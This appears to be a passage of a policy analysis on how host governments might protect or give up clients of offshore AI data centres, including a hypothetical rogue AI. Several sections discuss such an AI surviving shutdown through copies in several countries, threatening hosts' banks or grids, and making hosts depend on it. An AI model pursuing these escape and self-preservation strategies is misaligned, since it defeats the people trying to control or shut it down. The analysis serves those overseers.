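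They would also have to keep importing chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend continued, a site that matched the record today and received no new chips would have an eighth of the record capacity 21 months later. It could still do the same work, but a client that wanted to compete with the leading companies, or a host that had seized the site to do so, would quickly fall behind.

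### Who can reach the site from abroad

Hosting a data centre does not give a government sole authority over it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* reviewed 775 data centre projects, using public information up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total value. Among projects described as serving AI, the American share of the value was 56%. International law lets a state regulate its own companies abroad, so the US government might be able to order an American operator to cut off a customer in another country.

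The paper estimates that this reach might extend to about 76% of the world's compute. About 54% is in the United States, and American companies operate perhaps 48% of the rest. The estimate is rough because it uses money invested as a measure of compute. The registry also could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment outside the United States, and it probably misses many Chinese sites.

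The estimate is even less reliable for sheltered sites, because a client hiding from American law has good reason to avoid an American operator. Those sites would more likely have a local, Chinese or unknown operator. The host could also send police to an American-run building, and the staff would then have to choose between obeying the host and obeying the United States.

American control over chips probably reaches further. Every AI project in the registry with GPU information used American-designed GPUs. An export ban would make repairs and expansion harder, but it would not switch off chips the client already had. Axios describes a 2024 proposal for chips that would stop working without a valid licence. Versions of this technology exist, but they would need to be much harder to tamper with, and countries would have to agree to build them into all advanced chips.

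Outsiders can also attack the building. On 1 March 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon said the strikes had damaged the structures and disrupted their power supply (Fortune, 2026). Emirati authorities cut power to a cluster of Amazon's buildings because of a fire, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. The Uptime Institute considers this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The Bahrain site was attacked again in July, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). In September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that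 Amazon's sites in both countries were still offline.

In April, between the two attacks, Iran also published a map of Stargate UAE, a $30 billion site under construction whose location was not publicly known. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, cites two people who confirmed that the map was accurate. The UAE now plans to spread the wider project across several sites and may put some of it underground, although the company leading it says work is going as planned.

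The UAE is rich and hosts American troops, but it still could not protect data centres on its territory from Iranian attacks. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) doubts that concrete, jamming and air defences would reliably stop a long campaign by cheap drones. Legal guarantees, such as the "digital embassies" for foreign governments that CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* says Saudi Arabia and the UAE have proposed, would not help either, because they can bind only the host. Iran's attacks are good evidence that data centres are fragile, but not that a threat to bomb one would make the host close it, because Iran was already at war and was not trying to make its neighbours expel a client.

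### If the ruler falls or leaves office

The risk of a **coup** applies almost unchanged, since most rulers fall for reasons unrelated to their clients. A ruler with a 15% chance of losing office each year has a 61% chance of lasting three years. This risk may matter less to a data centre's owner than to a smuggler with a pier, because chips fall behind newer ones within a few years.

Unrest can stop the computers even when the ruler survives. Kazakhstan welcomed bitcoin miners after China banned them in 2021, and a government report expected them to pay $1.5 billion in taxes over five years, according to Fortune (2021). In January 2022, violent protests broke out over fuel prices and authoritarian rule. The largest telecom company shut down the internet, apparently on the president's orders, and the bitcoin network lost about 12% of its computing power within hours, as Fortune (2022) reported.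 The president wanted to silence the opposition and seems to have given no thought to the miners, although his government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars to support them.

After a coup, a company could still bring a claim against the state under an investment treaty. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* counts at least 2,608 investment agreements in force. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that stands to earn fees from such cases, acknowledges that tribunals usually award money rather than order a state to restore a permit. A bribe could defeat the claim, as it did for World Duty Free. A criminal group would have to buy protection again from the new ruler. A rogue AI could not claim under a treaty in its own name because it is neither a citizen nor a company, and the new ruler might prefer to take the computers it runs on rather than collect rent for them.

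**Succession** is probably the greater danger for a client of an elected government. A large data centre uses power that voters want and creates few permanent jobs, so an opposition candidate can easily campaign against it. Quinn Emanuel cites a count of at least 48 American projects, worth $156 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in 2025. Ireland's regulator stopped new grid connections for data centres around Dublin in 2021. It allowed them again in December 2025, but required new sites to have their own generators or batteries with enough capacity to match the power they take from the grid.

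The Irish rules applied to new data centres, but a government can also change the terms for investors who have already built. Spain attracted an estimated €13 billion of foreign investment in renewable energy by guaranteeing prices, and successive governments then cut the returns between 2010 and 2014. Investors brought more than fifty claims. They did better when they could point to a promise about their own plant than when they relied on a general law. A criminal group or a rogue AI might have a specific promise from a minister, but no tribunal would enforce it.

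New governments will probably reopen deals with companies, since this has happened in many industries. The prediction is less certain for secret clients. In Mexico, governors apparently ended the cartels' protection just by replacing officials. A new energy minister might similarly end a hidden data centre's protection by asking who was using so much electricity.

### Hold-up with a power switch and a copied model

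A host could practise **hold-up** more easily on a data centre than on a mine, because it would not need soldiers or engineers. It could reduce the electricity supply, blame the weather, and restore full power once the client agreed to pay more.

Ethiopia's bitcoin miners are the closest real example of a poor country selling power to foreign compute on a large scale. The Energy Mag's *Ethiopia Intends to Wind Down Bitcoin Mining Citing Grid Strain* (2025) reports that 19 of 21 operators with power contracts in 2025 were foreign-owned, mostly with Chinese money. They were attractive customers because they paid in foreign currency. In one year they paid the state power producer 50.4 billion birr, more than the 46 billion it received from the national utility, according to Ncube's *Data Miners Now Pay Ethiopia More for Power Than Its Own Utility* (2026).

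By September 2026, 31 cryptocurrency-mining companies were operating in Ethiopia and accounted for almost a third of the country's 9,730 MW of capacity, about three times the power supply for computing at the New Carlisle site. The state producer then cut their electricity in stages to 75%, 50% and finally 23% of the earlier level, although such customers had brought in 35% of its revenue the year before. InternetUA's *31 криптоферма залишилася без колишніх обсягів енергії* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the producer's chief executive blamed low water at the hydroelectric dams.

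Ethiopia's cuts came from a shortage, and even the best-paying customers suffered. This was not hold-up, since nothing suggests that Ethiopia was using the cuts to demand more money. Laos came closer to changing its mind about the bargain itself. It invited miners in 2021 to use spare hydropower, but in October 2025 it announced that it would end the programme and probably cut off their supply by early 2026. According to DW, officials complained that mining had created few jobs and took too much power in the dry season. Both governments were dealing with licensed companies, and a secret client would have even less chance to object.

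The host of an AI data centre could also take the model. Sealand's owners had little use for HavenCo's servers once they had driven out the person who understood them. But a host that copied the model weights could run the same AI on other chips. To see how much this could matter in the hold-up inequality, suppose that the client's future payments are worth 20 to the host, and that breaking the promise costs it 5 in reprisals and lost business. These values and those below are invented.

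| What the host does | What it gains | What is left after the cost of 5 | Compared with payments worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizes a plant that it can run only badly | 10 | 5 | Less, so it keeps the deal |
| Seizes the site and copies the model | 60 | 55 | More, so it seizes |
| Closes the site for an outside reward | 30 | 25 | More, so it surrenders the client |

This host would break its promise for any gain above 25. Unlike a host that seized a mine and lost the owner's payments, it could copy the model in secret and keep collecting the fees, which would give it 80 until the client found out. It could also copy the model first and then accept the outsiders' reward for closing the building. That would bring it 60 + 30 − 5 = 85, and the AI would survive on the host's own computers.

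The value of 60 depends on the client. A company at the frontier of AI would have the most valuable weights, and Yusuf Mahmood of RAND told Transformer that they would be significantly harder to secure at a site abroad. But the host would also lose more by stealing from such a company. If a treaty claim and being cut off from future chips raised that loss from 5 to 45, copying the model would bring a net gain of only 15, and the host would honor the deal.

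If a criminal group uses a model that anyone can download, a copy would be worth almost nothing and the host would do better to raise the rent. A rogue AI's weights could be very valuable, or they could be worth less than nothing because the copy would be another system that nobody controls. A host might still take them if it overestimated its skill, like the governments in Shotts's account that seized businesses and ruined them.

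The threat to cut the power is well supported, since Ethiopia and Laos have both limited or withdrawn electricity from foreign compute. The idea that a host would copy its guest's model is inferred from the host's incentives, because no well-documented protection bargain has yet ended that way.

### Outside pressure and betrayal

**Outside pressure** may work better on a host that needs foreign technology. According to The Straits Times, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for access to Nvidia's AI chips and other American equipment. This is good evidence that offering chips can persuade a government to change its AI partners. But the UAE was not giving up a client that had paid for its protection, and it could expect its many other dealings with China to continue. A poor government might be easier to win over, or might have so few uses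 for advanced chips that it would prefer cash.

The three clients would have different allies. A company would normally ask its home government for help, as Kennecott did in Chile, but a company hiding from its home government could not. A criminal group might have allies among officials in several countries, as Chen Zhi allegedly did. A rogue AI would probably have no government to defend it. The United States and China might both want it shut down, and the host would then lose its usual chance to play one power against another. Such agreement is far from certain, since one of them might prefer to obtain the AI's weights.

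**Betrayal** would also take a different form. Many hosts have put a company director or a gang leader on a plane, but a host could not hand over an AI in the same sense. It could instead let foreign investigators into the data centre to study the AI's records, trace its payments and look for copies elsewhere before anyone cut the power. This is similar to a host telling an enemy how a guest's fighters move.

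A minister would have much the same motive to betray an AI as to betray a human client, because the reward is worth the same to him. It is much harder to say whether he could do so unnoticed. An AI might monitor the computers around it better than bin Laden could monitor Sudan's officials, or it might depend on technicians who had already sold information about it.

### Would an AI be harder to give up?

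Even so, a rogue AI might keep its protector longer than Vesco or Carlos did. Carlos's career ended when Sudan surrendered him, but an AI might have copies in several countries. Outsiders would then gain less from closing any one site, so they would offer less for it. In the example above, a reward of 15 instead of 30 would leave the host with 10, so it would keep the client.

But a copy of the weights needs chips to run on. If the sheltered site held most of the AI's compute, closing it would still badly harm the AI, and the reward for closing it could stay high. The reward for closing the last known site might be very large. A client with good alternatives would also have less reason to keep paying this host. Having many copies therefore protects the AI's survival better than it protects any particular bargain.

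The host might also come to depend on the AI's work. The Taliban probably kept bin Laden partly because he supplied fighters as well as money. The *Rogue Replication Timeline* assumes that some nations would welcome rogue AIs for their labour. If an AI ran a government's tax system and hospital records, switching it off would do far more damage than losing a payment.

Ethiopia's power producer cut supply to customers who brought in more than a third of its revenue, which is some evidence against relying on dependence. Outsiders could also offer a replacement. Commercial AI models can already do much office work, so a foreign government could pay for a lawful service and the staff to install it. This would take time, and a host under sanctions might not be able to buy the service at all. Dependence is therefore a good reason to expect delay, especially where sanctions have left the host without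 other suppliers.

AI could make the ruler more secure. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that even dictators now need soldiers and officials to obey them, and that advanced AI could remove that need. By the loyalty formula, a more secure ruler would value the client's future payments more, and might refuse a reward he would once have accepted.

But the same paper also argues that AI could help plotters seize power and that an AI could be secretly loyal to someone else. A ruler who let a rogue AI run his security service could not reliably check whose side it was on. His officers might also move against him before machines replaced them. Forethought was describing systems far more capable than those of April 2025, working inside armies and governments. A weak state with few drones and unreliable electricity would probably be among the last to benefit.

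Fear of retaliation is harder to dismiss. A client that could disable the host's banks or power grid would make betrayal more harmful to the host. If that harm rose from 5 to 40, a reward of 30 would leave the host 10 worse off, even before counting the lost payments. Pakistan's army seems to have kept protecting Lashkar-e-Tayyiba partly because attacking it would have created another enemy.

A client able to threaten its host also gives the host a reason to seek outside help. If the host valued the payments at 20 but would give up 15 to be free of the threat, keeping the client would be worth only 5. If foreign experts could protect the host's networks well enough to bring its loss from breaking the deal back down to 5, any reward above 10 would make breaking it worthwhile. A host that expected the client to grow stronger would have good reason to call the experts early. But it might wait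 too long, as Pakistan's army apparently did, or it might not trust the experts to protect it.

Companies have a separate reason to expect a long stay. *Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023) predicted that AI businesses would seek out countries with weak rules, as shipowners do when they register their vessels in Panama or Liberia. Small states profit from these arrangements, and stronger ones have tolerated them for decades. The comparison fits a company avoiding a minor regulation fairly well, but not a rogue AI that stronger states see as a danger to themselves. Leaving is also easier for a shipowner, who can change flags without moving a building.

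Fear and dependence could thus make an AI harder for its host to give up than most human clients, but only while the AI is powerful or useful enough to matter to the host and still needs the host. Nobody knows how long that period would last.

### Signs that a bargain is weakening

Governments that want a site closed could watch for changes in what the client is worth to its host. Late payments came before the takeover of HavenCo, and Vesco was reportedly in debt to Cuba before his arrest. Outsiders would seldom see a secret client's accounts, but they might notice that the host had stopped building roads, that its officials had stopped getting new houses, or that it had found another source of foreign currency.

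Changes in the electricity supply are easier to see. Staged cuts, a new tariff for large users or a public complaint about the grid could mean that the host has begun to value the power more than it values the client, but they could also result from a drought. Satellite images can show whether building work has stopped, and thermal images can help show whether a site is running. Epoch AI used such images to find that the second phase of a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin had paused, but the pause was no sign that Wisconsin was about to turn against Microsoft.

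Legal and personnel changes may be better signs that a host is about to withdraw protection. Cambodia revoked Chen Zhi's citizenship a month before it arrested him. A host might cancel a data centre's licence, replace the official who deals with the client, or publicly claim that it never knew who was using the building. In Sudan, the people who had promised bin Laden protection were losing influence before he had to leave.

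The clearest sign that a host is reconsidering its client is that it privately asks about terms. In early 1996, Sudanese officials asked foreign governments what might ease the pressure on them. A host that asks what it would receive for closing a site has at least begun to compare the client with the alternatives. It may also be pretending that it is willing to cooperate so that the client will pay more.

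### What outsiders could offer or threaten

Cash is the simplest offer, and the legal income from a data centre may be easy to match. At the $0.0314 per kilowatt-hour that Ethiopia's miners were paying in 2025, a site drawing a constant 100 MW would pay about $27.5 million a year for electricity. But a client that could afford a $3.8 billion site could also pay much more than that. A large reward might also encourage other governments to shelter an AI in the hope of selling it later.

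Outsiders also have to make their promise credible. Sudan remained on the American list of terrorism sponsors for more than 24 years after it expelled bin Laden. A host that knows this may demand payment in advance, while the outsiders will worry that it has kept a copy of the weights. Paying in instalments tied to inspections would give both sides a reason to continue, much as later payments do in Thomas and Worrall's contract, but inspectors could still miss a copy on a hidden disk.

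Offering the government chips and access to foreign cloud services could replace the client's compute as well as its money. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) recommends offering partners compute somewhat below the frontier and keeping the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes an existing programme that approves data centre operators in advance for American chip exports if they follow strict rules. But offering the government chips would give more AI hardware to a state that has just sold shelter to a dangerous client.

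Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* explains how the balance of power could shift once the chips arrive. The host could stop its payments, return to Chinese suppliers or try to seize the chips, and the United States could respond by withdrawing export licences. Delivering the chips over several years would leave the sender with more influence than a single large shipment, but the slower reward would be less attractive to a ruler who expected to lose office soon.

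The outsiders can restrict chips without paying a reward, but the restrictions can lose their effect if overused. Egan warns that relying too heavily on them may alienate allies and encourage other countries to build supply chains without American parts. Orders to American operators have a similar drawback, because each one would give foreign customers a reason to choose a non-American operator.

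Closer monitoring of compute could help outsiders find hidden clients and check that a host had kept its word. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the objections: monitoring collects information about lawful customers, abusive governments could misuse it, and many countries already resent American dominance of the technology. A host could use that resentment to present a refusal to cooperate as a defence of its sovereignty.

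General sanctions would hurt a weak economy, but they might also make the host more dependent on the client, as they may have done with the Taliban. Measures aimed at the officials who receive the payments would have less of that effect, but they require good evidence about who those officials are. American sanctions on two Cambodian senators have not led Cambodia to act against them.

An attack could disable a site for months, judging by Amazon's experience in the Gulf. It would also risk killing workers and starting a war, and the host's public might rally to the client. Copies elsewhere would survive, as would any the host had made. Cutting the cables or power lines would probably kill fewer people than bombing the building, but a country whose hospitals shared the power supply would be unlikely to consider it minor.
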